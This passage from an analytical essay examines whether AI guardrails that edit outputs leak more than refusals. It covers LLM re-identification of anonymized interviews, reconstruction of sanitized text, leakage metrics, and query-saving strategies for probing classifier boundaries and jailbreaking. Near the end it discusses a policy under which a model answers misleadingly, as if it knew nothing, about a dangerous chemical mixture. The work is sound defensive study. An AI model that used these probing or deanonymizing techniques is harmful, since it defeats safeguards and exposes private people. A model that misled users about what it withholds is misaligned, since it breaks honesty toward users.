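Both filters followed their own rules. There is no reason for a program that looks for personal data to remove "again", which identifies people only to a reader who has the programmes. A fixed label would have hidden the length of the name and left 12 candidates in the first copy instead of three, but it would still have shown that the missing word was a name.

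The layout of the remaining text can also reveal what was removed, even when no mask is visible. *Story Beyond the Eye* (Bland, Iyer and Levchenko, 2022) examined 11 popular tools for blacking out text in PDF files. The characters in a PDF have exact positions, and tiny horizontal shifts can reveal which name fits under the black box, even if the tool has deleted the name. The researchers used these shifts to recover text from hundreds of real redactions, including some in government documents. A chat window lays out its text from scratch, so this leak mainly concerns guardrails that edit finished documents.

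### Naming people after the names are gone

Charpentier and Lison (2025), in *Re-identification of De-identified Documents with Autoregressive Infilling*, tested how well software can fill in masked details. Their system searches a collection of background documents for relevant passages, then uses a language model to guess each masked item. They varied what the collection contained, and the table shows how often the smaller of their two models restored an item exactly.

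| Masked texts | No background documents | Related documents | Related documents and the other originals | All of these and the text's own original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia biographies | 6% | 8% | 10% | 80% |
| European court rulings | 1% | 11% | 14% | 66% |
| Synthetic clinical notes | 18% | 19% | 42% | 91% |

The paper's headline figure of 80% comes from the last column, where the attacker's collection includes the unmasked text, so the task is close to looking up the answer. Without that text, the system did much worse. The smaller model recovered none of the details that identify a person directly, such as names in the court rulings, when it had no background documents, and about 1% when it had related ones.

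However, an attacker may not need to recover the masked text to identify the person. When Charpentier and Lison left every mask in place and had another model rank the 127 possible applicants in the court rulings, the right one was in the top ten for 28% of rulings, compared with 8% for random guessing.

Recent language models can also search the web, and most of the evidence about them comes from one dataset. In December 2025, Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals about their use of AI, after removing identifying details. According to *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), the removed details included names, advisers and publication titles, while technical descriptions and clues about roles remained. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, linked six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. *Large-scale online deanonymization with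 LLMs* (2026) describes a similar test in which the system re-identified nine of 33 scientists.

Those scientists had discussed particular research projects, which made them unusually easy to find. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews and verified 43 matches, or 3.4%. The dataset has no answer key, so this figure could include wrong matches and leave out people the search missed.

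Wen and Li wrote 822 artificial interviews based on real people who had answered questions on Reddit under their own names, so the correct identities were known. They removed the names and asked 15 model setups to identify the speakers. The best five succeeded 47–48% of the time. Three open-weight models identified 15–28% of the speakers without web search, using what they had learned in training.

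The models' confidence ratings also distinguished right guesses from wrong ones fairly well. For the six strongest setups with web search, 18–45% of all proposed names were right, compared with 89–97% of those the models marked as high-confidence. An attacker could therefore discard most of the wrong names without checking them by hand.

Wen and Li then tried several ways of editing the text further, using 143 interviews whose speakers at least one setup had already identified. The table gives averages over 12 setups.

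| Further editing | Characters changed | Speakers identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 75.1% |
| Mask places, organisations and other named items | 0.42% | 62.0% |
| Mask them and paraphrase | 1.50% | 45.9% |
| Cut passages that a model had learned to flag as identifying | 2.64% | 35.1% |
| Replace true details with false ones | 0.85% | 34.2% |

After masking, at least one of the 12 setups could still name the speaker in 85.3% of these interviews. That figure would be lower for a typical interview, because the sample excluded speakers whom no setup had found and everyone in it had a public profile, so the comparison between rows is more useful. Masking removes only listed categories of information, but a job description, a project and a date can together identify someone even if none of them is on the list. Adding false details also often failed to hide the speaker, because some models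 detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors.

*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (2026) concludes that sanitization "cannot withstand motivated adversaries". That seems right for people with a detailed public record, but the evidence doesn't establish it for everyone else, because so few of the real interviews have been matched to a person.

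### Undoing word-by-word changes

Some privacy tools change words at random instead of masking them, so that nobody can be sure what the original was. The usual standard for such tools is differential privacy, which limits how much any output can reveal about the input. In the version for text that a user alters before sending it, a random procedure M satisfies the standard if, for any two inputs x and x′ and any output z,

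Pr[M(x) = z] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) = z].

The number ε is the privacy budget, and smaller values give more protection. If a reader initially thinks two words are equally likely to be the original, seeing the output can shift the odds to at most 2.7 to 1 with ε = 1, 55 to 1 with ε = 4, and about 163,000 to 1 with ε = 12. A limit as high as the last one guarantees almost no protection.

Meisenbacher, Bodea and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-edged Sword of LLM-based Data Reconstruction*, explain that a document of n words, each altered with a privacy budget of 3, has a total budget of 3n because the budgets add up. They also add up when a reader compares two copies. If a tool alters a word twice, independently, with a budget of ε each time, the two results together have a budget of 2ε, so the word is less protected from a reader who has both.

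A common method turns a word into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, adds random noise and outputs the nearest word. Most of these methods meet only a weaker standard, in which the exponent is ε multiplied by the distance between the two words' meanings. A reader would still struggle to tell whether the original word was "Paris" or "London", but might be able to tell "Paris" from "spoon". Replacing words one for one also preserves the document's length.

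The tool alters each word separately, but a reader can consider them together. Tong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Vulnerability of Text Sanitization*, worked out the best possible guess. Given a replacement word y and its surroundings c, the reader should choose the original x that maximizes

Pr(y | x) × Pr(x) × Pr(c | x, y).

The chance that y was originally x depends on how often the tool turns x into y, how common x is, and how well x fits the surroundings. Suppose a sanitized sentence reads "She ordered a juice with steamed milk", and the tool is equally likely to turn "coffee" or "soda" into "juice". If "coffee" is three times as common as "soda" and 20 times as likely to appear with steamed milk, the odds are 60 to 1 that the original word was "coffee".

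At ε = 4, Tong and colleagues' practical version of this rule recovered about 50% of the sensitive words in sentences from film reviews. They estimated that the best achievable rate was 52.5%. The attacker knew how the tool worked and had 1,000 similar sentences to learn from.

Pang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Reconstruction of Differentially Private Text Sanitization via Large Language Models*, asked chatbots to restore altered passages from Wikipedia. One passage described the 59th Eurovision Song Contest, held in Copenhagen. The sanitization tool had changed "59th" to "31st" and removed the mentions of Copenhagen and Denmark. GPT-4 restored all three. The table shows the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 284 passages.

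| Budget per word (ε) | Passages with at least one detail restored | Average share of details restored |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 94% | 56% |
| 8 | 77% | 27% |
| 4 | 9% | 1% |

A passage counts towards the 94% the researchers emphasize even if the model restored a single date and missed everything else. The 1% at ε = 4 doesn't necessarily contradict Tong and colleagues' 50%, because the two tools differ. The one in the film-review test picks replacements from a limited set of similar words, so the same ε can hide much less.

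These Wikipedia passages were probably in the chatbots' training data, which helps with restoring details about Eurovision but wouldn't help with a private letter. Pang and colleagues also trained smaller models to restore text and tested them on passages that weren't in their training data. At ε = 12, one of these models restored 17.5% of the details in the new passages, compared with 19.5% in Wikipedia passages from its training data. The comparison is rough because the passages were different, but it suggests that a model doesn't need to have memorized the exact text to restore details.

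Meisenbacher and colleagues measured whether restoring a text makes its author easier to identify. Restoration did make authors easier to identify in emails from the energy company Enron. For one tool at a lenient setting, a classifier trained on ordinary emails identified the author 15% of the time from the altered text and 29% of the time after GPT-4o mini had restored it. With restaurant and shop reviews, restoration sometimes had the opposite effect. At one strict setting, the success rate of a classifier trained on altered reviews fell from 74% to 26%, perhaps because the chatbot had replaced traces of the author's style with its own. A publisher can benefit from this effect by running the chatbot before releasing the text, but an attacker who has the altered text can skip the restoration.

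*Protecting User Prompts Via Character-Level Differential Privacy* (Batan Arachchige, Asghar and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that some removed content stays hidden. Its tool randomly changes individual characters, then has a chatbot repair the text. In tests on medical records and the Enron emails, chatbots restored many ordinary words, but they restored private details at close to the rate expected for random strings of characters. In one example, the chatbot recovered "correspondence" from "cbrr/MpondenXe" but turned the damaged name "Harlan" into "Halld".

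The researchers argue that if language models can't recover a word, other methods are very unlikely to. But they tested only GPT-4o mini and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both small and now old. Hiding a name also doesn't hide the person if the repaired text still describes their job and latest project. Even so, the result fits the other experiments, where common or publicly known content is much easier to restore than a detail that appears nowhere else.

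### Harmful knowledge from harmless answers

For harmful content, the removed material is usually an instruction or an explanation, and a reader might work it out from several answers that were each acceptable. Glukhov, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Breach By A Thousand Leaks*, propose a way to measure this. Safety tests usually ask whether a model produced a forbidden text. Glukhov and colleagues instead ask how much more confident the reader has become in the correct answer to a forbidden question. They call this impermissible information leakage and define it as

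IIL = p₁ × log(p₁ / p₀),

where p₀ is the reader's belief in the correct answer before seeing the model's responses and p₁ is the belief afterwards. Suppose a reader has no idea which of four answers is right, so p₀ = 0.25, and the responses raise this to 0.75. With logarithms to base 2, the leakage is 0.75 × log₂ 3, or about 1.19 bits. Certainty would have given 2 bits.

Multiplying by p₁ keeps a hopeless guess from counting as dangerous. A belief that rises from 0.1 to 0.9 and one that rises from 0.001 to 0.009 both grow ninefold, but the first counts as 2.85 bits and the second as 0.03, because the second reader still almost certainly has the wrong answer.

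The expected leakage is the average over all the responses the service might give. It resembles the mutual information used earlier for policy leakage, except that it counts only harmful answers, because the provider does not need to prevent a reader from becoming convinced of a harmless falsehood.

Glukhov and colleagues then consider a service that keeps the expected leakage from any single question below a limit ε, whatever the question and whatever the reader believed beforehand, within a specified range. (This ε is an amount of leakage, not the privacy budget of the previous section.) They prove that k questions, asked in separate conversations, leak at most

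kε + D,

where D accounts for answers that reveal more together than separately. For example, one answer might say that a party is three days after a concert, and another might give the date of the concert. Neither gives the date of the party, but together they do. If the answers are independent of one another, given what the reader already believes, D is zero. A provider who wanted to keep the total from 100 such questions below 1 bit would then have to limit each one to 0.01 bits.

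One way to enforce a limit is randomised response, a technique from surveys on sensitive subjects. The service delivers the model's answer with probability t and otherwise returns something safe, such as an empty message. The safe message must tell the reader nothing about the harmful answer. Glukhov and colleagues set

t = ε / (the largest expected leakage from any question),

or t = 1 if that ratio is above 1. If the worst question would leak 1.19 bits on average and the limit is 0.1, then t is 0.084, and users get about one answer in 12. With the limit of 0.01 bits, they get one in 119.

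An empty message is useless to honest users, so the average usefulness of the service falls to t times its former value wherever the mechanism applies. Providers are unlikely to run a chatbot that gives empty replies to 118 of every 119 questions. To use the mechanism, a provider would also have to know the worst-case leakage over all possible questions and readers, which would be very hard to calculate for a real chatbot.

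The researchers also prove a more general limit that applies to every mechanism that keeps leakage below ε, including one that rewrites answers. It concerns users who want to learn something, and it measures usefulness as the information they gain. That gain can't exceed the sum of three amounts:

- the leakage limit ε;
- the uncertainty about the user's question that would remain for someone who knew the answer to the forbidden one;
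- whatever the response teaches a malicious reader about harmless answers.

A pharmacist and a poisoner might both ask which two medicines are dangerous together. They need the same answer, so a response that gives the poisoner almost no information can't give the pharmacist much either. If the pharmacist asks about opening hours, which the poisoner doesn't need, the theorem's limit hardly matters. The theorem predicts a serious loss of usefulness only where honest and malicious users need the same knowledge. A service can avoid that loss by accepting more leakage, as chatbots that answer pharmacists' questions already do.

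### When a missing step matters

There seems to be no published test of how often readers can restore what a rewriting guardrail has cut from a harmful answer. The privacy experiments are an imperfect substitute. A masked name may appear nowhere else, in which case revealing it causes harm that would not otherwise have happened. A dangerous step, by contrast, may already be in a library book, or only a specialist may be able to supply it.

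Glukhov and colleagues' formula helps separate these cases. For example, a guardrail might delete a bread recipe's instruction to let the dough rise. The beliefs in this table are invented.

| Reader | Belief in the right step before | Belief after reading the edited recipe | Leakage in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baker | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.06 |
| Keen cook | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.19 |
| Beginner | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 |

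If a sanitized bread recipe leaves out the step between kneading and baking, a baker learns almost nothing from it because they already know the step, and a beginner doesn't know enough to work it out. A cook learns the most, because they can tell from the surrounding steps that something is missing and narrow down what it is. For dangerous subjects, the readers to worry about are likewise those who have some training but still need the missing information.

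If the step is public, the beginner may do better than the table suggests. In Wen and Li's tests, the models named the right person 91% of the time once that person had appeared in the search results, and the hard part was finding the right page. Technical vocabulary left in an edited answer could make a public step easier to find, even if nobody could guess the step from the text. A reader who noticed a gap would also know there was something to look for. The provider can't prevent the search, but it can cut enough of the surrounding text to avoid suggesting search terms.

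Guesses about a procedure are also harder to check than guesses about a name. Someone who suspects that the soloist is Miriam can look her up, but someone who has guessed a missing step may have to try it or ask an expert. A language model could supply the guess, but anyone with access to a model that would give the correct step would not need the edited answer.

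## Does knowing the rules make a guardrail easier to defeat?

Someone who has learned what a guardrail objects to hasn't yet got anything past it. The argument that edits weaken security needs four premises:

1. An edit reveals more about the guardrail than a refusal does.
2. The prober couldn't easily have learned the same thing elsewhere.
3. What the prober learns helps them get forbidden content through.
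4. Learning it from refusals would have cost much more.

The calculations and experiments so far support the claim that edits reveal more, at least when a guardrail masks or deletes small pieces of text. Whether the rest of the argument holds depends on what the prober has learned.

### Rules, boundaries and mistakes

A prober could learn the written rule, the boundary between what the filter masks and what it passes, or the filter's mistakes. Suppose the park's written rule is "no swearing". The filter's boundary falls between "damn", which it masks, and "darn", which it passes. Its mistakes include passing a swear word too new to be on its list and masking "dam" in a sentence about the reservoir.

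Let H be the set of texts that the written rules forbid, and B the set that the guardrail acts on. The decision boundary is the edge of B. A text in B but not in H, like "dam", is a false alarm. An attacker needs a miss, which is a text in H but not in B, like the new swear word.

Knowing H barely helps the attacker, because someone who wants instructions for building a weapon already knows that the rules forbid them. Knowing the boundary is more useful, because the attacker can judge whether a text on the accepted side is still harmful, and an attacker who already knows of a miss can use it immediately.

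Knowing the written rules does help an attacker when those rules leave something out. The filter released with Stable Diffusion didn't check for violence, so it didn't stop anyone who wanted gory pictures. But the problem was a gap in the policy, which keeping the policy secret would not have fixed.

A prober can learn about the guardrail's boundary from a typical before-and-after pair, but the pair doesn't include harmful text that the guardrail misses. The edited text passes, usually because the harmful part is gone. If the rewriting fails, as it often did in the tests by Lek and colleagues, the edited text may still be harmful and get past the guardrail. A service that checked its rewrites with a flawed classifier could then deliver that text to the user.

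The other exception is that a mask also shows what the guardrail left alone. If a visitor types 20 swear words and the park's filter masks 18, the visitor learns which two it missed from a single query. A blocking filter would refuse the whole list, along with any smaller group that included one of the 18, so the visitor would need about 20 queries to try the words more or less one by one.

Getting past the guardrail may not be enough, because Wang and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the guardrail allows the text and the model then produces something harmful. Suppose the guardrail lets through one hostile prompt in 10, and the model gives a harmful answer to one in 20 of those. An attacker who doesn't know which prompts get through succeeds once in 200 attempts. Knowing this raises the success rate tenfold, to one in 20, but the other 19 attempts still fail.

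### The case against secrecy

In 1883, the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned everything about it except the key. Security engineers have since applied the principle to many other systems. Designs tend to leak, so a defence that works only while its design is secret will eventually fail. The Chinese censorship lists described earlier leaked when programmers took them to new employers.

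AI developers partly follow this advice. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out how the company wants its models to behave, and anyone may reuse it. Many of its rules come with a sample request, an acceptable reply and an unacceptable one. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), the request is often "a hard prompt near an important decision boundary". OpenAI therefore publishes examples of its intended boundary that a prober would otherwise have to collect. It does so partly to help people tell whether an odd reply is a bug or a deliberate choice, and to let them object to the choice.

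OpenAI leaves some internal policy distinctions out of the document, though, and calls it "an interface, not an implementation". Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), the equivalent for the Claude models, also allows for narrower guidelines that Anthropic may use in training without publishing them widely. Both documents are about the model, and a separate guardrail can follow its own rules. Their publication suggests that the two companies see little danger in revealing most of H, but not that they would reveal where their classifiers go wrong.

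Developers of open guard models such as LlamaGuard reveal that too, since anyone can download the model and look for its misses in private. If a chatbot uses one of these models unaltered, its edits add almost nothing to what a prober could learn from a downloaded copy. The developers evidently think the benefits of releasing these models outweigh the exposure, but that doesn't show the exposure is harmless.

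The main problem with applying Kerckhoffs's principle here is that a classifier has nothing like a key. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values, a wrong guess gives no hint of how close it was, and the owner can quickly replace a leaked key. An attacker can defeat a classifier by finding a single text it wrongly accepts, without recovering its internal numbers. A text that the classifier only just rejects is a better starting point than a random one. Replacing the classifier requires retraining, which takes time and may leave many of the same mistakes in place. Kerckhoffs was right that designers shouldn't depend on secrecy, but his principle doesn't show that disclosure is harmless.

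Published rules also don't show where a model fails to follow them. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) tested how well six OpenAI models followed the company's Model Spec, using 596 prompts that covered 225 of its clauses. A separate run of GPT-5 Thinking graded the responses, and compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Someone who had read the Model Spec and assumed that the best of these models always obeyed it would have been wrong about one prompt in nine. Without knowing which prompts were the exceptions, they would still have lacked about half a bit of information per prompt about whether the model complied.

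Those figures are for models, and a guardrail's could be quite different. Many of the failures would also be useless to an attacker, since the rules cover tone and style as well as safety. But the prompts were simple everyday requests, and people looking for exceptions would presumably find more.

### A refusal is still an answer

*Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (Davies, Giglemiani and colleagues, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) showed that an automated attack could defeat the strongest safeguards deployed by industry. The attack used only a yes-or-no signal from each query, though it set off many flags.

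A service that replaced all its edits with refusals would therefore still be an oracle, possibly a sufficient one. OpenAI makes a similar point about confidential instructions. A refusal reveals only one bit, but someone could guess a secret text one word at a time and treat each refusal as confirmation. If the secret has ten words and each could be any of 1,000, guessing the whole text at once could take 10³⁰ attempts, while confirming each word in turn takes at most 10,000.

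What edits give an attacker, then, is a saving in queries. Let Nₑ be the number of queries an attack needs when the guardrail edits, Nᵣ the number it needs when the guardrail refuses, and Q the number the attacker can send before running out of money or losing access. Edits turn a failed attack into a successful one only if

Nₑ ≤ Q < Nᵣ.

If an attack takes 100 queries against a guardrail that edits and 1,000 against one that refuses, the choice of guardrail decides the outcome only for attackers who can send at least 100 queries but fewer than 1,000. An attacker who can send 5,000 succeeds against both, and the edits save them 900 queries, which may be worth a few dollars. The choice therefore matters most at services that limit queries or ban suspicious accounts, and very little at services that let anyone probe indefinitely.

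Nobody seems to have measured how much Nₑ and Nᵣ differ for a real attack. The large savings calculated earlier were for recovering a whole word list or copying a whole model, but an attacker may need only one forbidden text to get through. If one in 50 does, an attacker who tries them at random will need 50 attempts on average. The attacker only needs to see that one passed, so it doesn't matter whether the guardrail edits or refuses the others.

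If only one text in 100,000 gets through, random attempts are impractical and the attacker needs guidance from each failure. An edit usually gives better guidance than a refusal, so the information in edits should help an attacker more against a strong classifier than against a weak one. This is a problem for developers who hope that a good enough classifier makes the leak harmless. A surrogate could let the attacker do much of the search on their own computer, but only if it copied the original's mistakes as well as its rules.

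### What honest users gain from seeing an edit

Most people whose text a guardrail edits are probably not attacking anything. If one message in 1,000 is hostile, and the guardrail edits 90% of hostile messages and 1% of harmless ones, then out of a million messages it edits 900 hostile ones and 9,990 harmless ones. About 11 in 12 edits are therefore to harmless messages. A few people probing heavily could raise the hostile share of edits, but they would still be a small share of the people whose text is edited.

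An honest user who sees a mistaken edit can reword the text or report the mistake. A visitor who asks about the dam and sees hash marks in place of the word will guess what happened. The user whose "cross-stitch giraffe" kept producing content warnings had nothing to correct and little to report. Reports also help the operator, who would otherwise have to find the false alarms itself.

Explanations may also reduce later violations. In a 2019 study of 32 million Reddit posts, Shagun Jhaver, Amy Bruckman and Eric Gilbert found that explaining why a post had been removed lowered the odds that moderators would remove the same user's later posts. Explanations from human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for automated guardrails. The study was observational, so moderators may have given explanations more often to users who were likely to improve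 anyway. It also covered people who post in public, and a chatbot's user may not care about its rules.

Marking every edit also lets readers know that the guardrail hasn't changed the unmarked text. Once they learn that a service edits silently, they have to wonder whether each answer was edited, even though the guardrail left the great majority alone.

### Does EU law require an explanation?

Article 17 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires hosting services, which store information at their users' request, to give reasons when they restrict content because it is illegal or breaks their terms. *Fair Moderation Process* (Husovec, 2024) lists redaction among these restrictions. The service must identify the rule, explain why the content breaks it and tell the user how to appeal, all as precisely as is reasonably possible. The exceptions cover deceptive bulk advertising, certain orders from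 authorities and users the service can't contact, but not people who might use the explanation to study the filter.

The duty applies to "information provided by the recipient of the service", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Statement of reasons*. That describes a Roblox player's message much better than a chatbot's answer. Lorente and Gardhouse (2026), in *Between search and platform*, conclude that a model's outputs don't meet the definition of hosted content. They argue that stored prompts do, as do custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that users build and can share. Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026) likewise treats the prompt as the only thing the user provides.

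The table applies these arguments to four kinds of edit. No court appears to have ruled on any of them.

| What the service edits | Who provided it | Does Article 17 apply? |
|---|---|---|
| A player's message on Roblox | The player | Probably |
| A custom GPT shared with the public | The user who built it | Probably |
| A prompt, before the model reads it | The user | Unclear, since nobody else was going to see it |
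| A chatbot's answer | The service | Probably not |

The European Commission has since brought ChatGPT under the Act's strictest tier. Euronews' *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (2026) reports that on August 31, 2026, the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine and put Roblox and Reddit in the matching category for platforms. OpenAI has until January 2027 to meet the additional duties, according to Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*. The duties include assessing the risks ChatGPT poses to society and paying for yearly independent audits.

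The designation doesn't extend Article 17 to ChatGPT's answers. The article binds hosting services, and legal scholars disagree about whether search engines are hosts. Even if they are, the user might not get the explanation. Husovec concludes that a search engine that removes a link would owe its reasons to the website behind the link. By analogy, OpenAI might owe an explanation to a news site that ChatGPT had stopped linking to, but not to the person who asked the question.

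Where the duty does apply, complying with it needn't help attackers much. A service that names the rule reveals only what its published terms already contain. If it also identified the offending passage, it would reveal roughly what a mask does, but it is unclear how often the requirement to be "as precise as reasonably possible" calls for identifying the passage.

### Editing without telling the user

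Silent editing misleads people even when no law forbids it and nobody is probing. If the park's filter deletes the sentence about the geese, the visitor takes "The trail is open until six" for the whole answer and encounters the geese without warning. Someone whose translation app drops a line from a letter will assume the writer never wrote it.

Hiding edits adds little security, as the censorship researchers' results showed. Probers routinely compare the original and edited versions. Hiding an edit works best on ordinary users, who rarely compare them, but the operator has the least reason to hide it from those users.

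Anthropic prohibits this kind of behaviour in its model, Claude. Claude may decline without giving its reasons, but it should make clear that it isn't helping, and it must not present a deliberately worse answer as its best. These rules apply to the model and not to a filter placed after it, but the user gets the same false impression whichever component cut the text.

Under OpenAI's October 2025 rules, a model should generally refuse rather than lie, and lie rather than reveal confidential information. OpenAI makes an exception when a refusal would itself confirm a dangerous secret, in which case the model should answer as if it didn't know. In OpenAI's example, a user describes mixing three chemicals in an order that would make a chemical weapon, and asks whether the model knows of any use for this. The approved reply is that the model isn't aware of any such applications, but that the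 process sounds like some kind of industrial synthesis. OpenAI compares this to an employee of high integrity protecting confidential information, and expects such questions to be extremely rare in normal use.

The approved reply does prevent the one-bit leak, at least for someone who believes it. But the same question could come from a warehouse worker who has found the three chemicals on one shelf with a note about mixing them, and the reply would lead that worker to think the note described an ordinary industrial process. Under Anthropic's rule, Claude could decline to discuss the mixture but would have to say that it was declining. That would reveal one bit to a would-be poisoner, but it would also give the worker a reason to call an expert.

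## How can an edit be made less informative?

A service can make its edits less informative by sending less data, cutting larger pieces of text, or changing text that broke no rule. It can also mislead people who probe it outright. Sending less data harms honest users the least.

### Sending only the finished text

A service can check a whole answer before displaying any of it, which engineers call output buffering. The user then never sees a draft to compare with the edited version. This would have stopped the Chinese chatbots from showing users the answers they withdrew.

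Buffering an answer until the guardrail has checked all of it delays the response. If a model writes 50 words a second, a user waits ten seconds for a 500-word answer that would otherwise have started to appear at once. Releasing the answer in checked chunks of 50 words cuts the wait to about a second. But if the guardrail flags the sixth chunk, the user has already read five and knows roughly where the problem began. Buffering also doesn't hide an edit when the user supplied the original text, as with a translation.

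Software can undo the benefit of a less informative edit by attaching the removed text to it. The *RedactOutputContent* manual page for Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, describes a record with a field for the replacement text and an optional field for the original text that the guardrail blocked. A developer who forwards the whole record to the browser also sends any original text it contains. Keeping the original only in the server's log avoids this.

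Developers can also remove labels such as Doubao's risk numbers. Users lose nothing if the page never displayed the labels. A displayed category is more useful to them, since it might have told the person asking for a cross-stitch giraffe what to change.

Timing can also reveal an edit. If a rewritten answer takes two seconds longer than an untouched one, the prober can detect the edit by measuring response times, unless the service makes every answer take the same amount of time.

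### Cutting more than the trigger

Deleting a whole sentence or section hides which of its words was the trigger. The table shows how much this hides for a 1,000-word passage when the prober knows that exactly one word triggers the guardrail, regardless of the words around it.

| What the guardrail removes | Harmless words lost | Possible triggers after one query | Queries needed to find the trigger |
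|---|---|---|---|
| The word | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Its sentence (20 words) | 19 | 20 | 2 |
| Its section (200 words) | 199 | 200 | 5 |
| The whole passage | 999 | 1,000 | 10 |

The prober needs so few queries because they can rearrange the remaining candidates. When the guardrail deletes a sentence, the prober puts each of its 20 words into a separate sentence of harmless filler and sees which sentence disappears. With five sections per passage, each query divides the number of candidates by about five, whereas a refusal only lets the prober halve it.

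As cuts get larger, honest users lose proportionally more text, but the prober's work grows much more slowly. If a guardrail cuts a 20-word sentence instead of one word, an honest user loses 19 more words and the prober needs one more query. The prober would need more queries against a classifier that takes context into account, because the filler could change its verdict.

The censorship research casts doubt on this design, since Citizen Lab's program identifies triggers using only yes-or-no answers. Larger cuts do more to prevent content leakage, because they also remove clues to the missing text.

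### Writing a new answer

A minimal edit leaves most of the original words in place, which makes the change easy to find. A service can avoid this by discarding the draft and having a model write a new, safe answer. OpenAI trained its models to write a safe answer from the start, so there is often no harmful draft for a guardrail to edit.

*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes safe-completion training, which OpenAI used for GPT-5. Earlier models learned to judge the request and then either comply or refuse, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 fully answered a question about igniting pyrotechnics but refused a more suspicious-sounding request for the same information.

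Safe-completion training judges the answer instead. The model first learns from examples to choose between a full answer, a general answer without operational detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. It then practises on further prompts and receives a reward for each answer,

r = h × s,

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the policy makes s zero. A refusal can still earn a high h if it explains itself and suggests something useful. The scores in this table are invented.

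| Answer | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete dangerous instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| Useful answer with one borderline detail | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| General explanation and a safer alternative | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Bare refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |

The formula multiplies the two scores, so a severe violation or a useless answer keeps the result low, however high the other score is.

The researchers compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking. Outside reviewers read pairs of answers to 2,000 ChatGPT prompts on illicit behaviour, without knowing which model had written each answer.

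| | Refusal training | Safe completions | o3 | GPT-5 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers rated safe | 87% | 90% | 85% | 90% |
| Judged more helpful than its rival | 30% | 53% | 32% | 56% |

The first pair of columns is the better test of the training, since GPT-5 Thinking also differed from o3 in its design, data and general ability. On a larger set of about 9,000 prompts, an automated grader found GPT-5 Thinking safer than o3 by 9 percentage points when the user's intent was unclear and by 10 when it was malicious. Its unsafe answers were also less harmful. On biology prompts, 14.7% of them posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. In the controlled comparison, however, safe completions did slightly worse than refusal training on malicious requests for help with illicit acts.

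None of these tests measured policy leakage, but GPT-5's published answer to the pyrotechnics question suggests that a new answer can still reveal a lot about the policy. GPT-5 listed the details it was withholding, then offered a template with symbols in place of numbers. The list revealed little because it mostly repeated the user's question, but the offer showed that the policy restricted specific values and not the whole subject.

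A partial answer can leak almost as much as a masked one. If someone asks for eight details and the model supplies five, they can see how the policy treated each of the eight, however the model words its answer. A vague answer would leak less, but it would be less useful, and it would mislead the user if it didn't mention that something was missing.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) presents a method for adding explanations and constructive alternatives to refusals without changing which requests are refused. A prober could still tell whether a request had been refused.

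New answers hide edits better in open-ended conversation than in translation, where a missing sentence still stands out.

### Rewriting everything

If a guardrail rewords only the texts that break a rule, any rewording shows a prober that the guardrail flagged the text. A service can remove this signal by sending every text through the same rewriter, so that texts that break no rule are changed too. Timing also reveals less if all texts go through the same steps.

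But the rewriter must remove forbidden content more reliably than harmless content, and repeated queries expose the difference, as in the earlier example of a rephrased passage. The service could save its first rewrite of each text and return it whenever someone resubmits that text, but the prober could still test a word by putting it in many different texts.

No one seems to have tested uniform rewriting as a defence against probing. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, provide indirect evidence about what survives rewording. They trained small models to copy a larger one from its answers to 1,000 queries, then repeated the training after paraphrasing the answers or translating them into French and back. They did this with three sets of answers, each with a different kind of hidden mark meant to identify copies.

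| Change to the training answers | Fall in the copy's accuracy on standard tests | Fall in its resemblance to the original |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | 0.1–3.6 percentage points | 54–57% |
| Translate to French and back | 5.2–11.4 percentage points | 77–89% |

After paraphrasing, the copies' answers resembled the original's much less, but the copies did nearly as well on the tests. Paraphrasing may hide a model's wording but leave the substance for others to learn. Alternatively, the small model may already have been able to do most of the tasks, which is plausible because accuracy from this copying method barely changed between 100 and 10,000 queries. The experiment copied general abilities, which may survive rewording better or worse than a guardrail's rules.

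Uniform rewriting makes the service worse for honest users. In the earlier example, a guardrail edited 10,890 out of a million messages. A uniform rewriter would change all million, including contracts, poems and computer code that rewording may ruin. The service can disclose that it rewrites everything, but that wouldn't help a park visitor whose rewritten answer had lost its warning about the geese.

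### Refusals that the asker could have predicted

Research on databases provides a stricter standard for decisions that leak nothing. *Simulatable auditing* (Kenthapadi, Mishra and Nissim, 2005) studies databases that answer questions about groups while keeping individual values private. An auditor program refuses any question whose answer would reveal an individual's value, but the refusal itself can reveal that value.

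Suppose three employees received bonuses of a, b and c thousand dollars, and the database has already disclosed that max(a, b, c) = 5. Someone then asks for max(a, b).

- If max(a, b) is 5, the auditor can answer safely. The asker learns that a or b is 5 but not which, and c could be anything up to 5.
- If max(a, b) is less than 5, then c must be 5. An answer would reveal this, so the auditor refuses.

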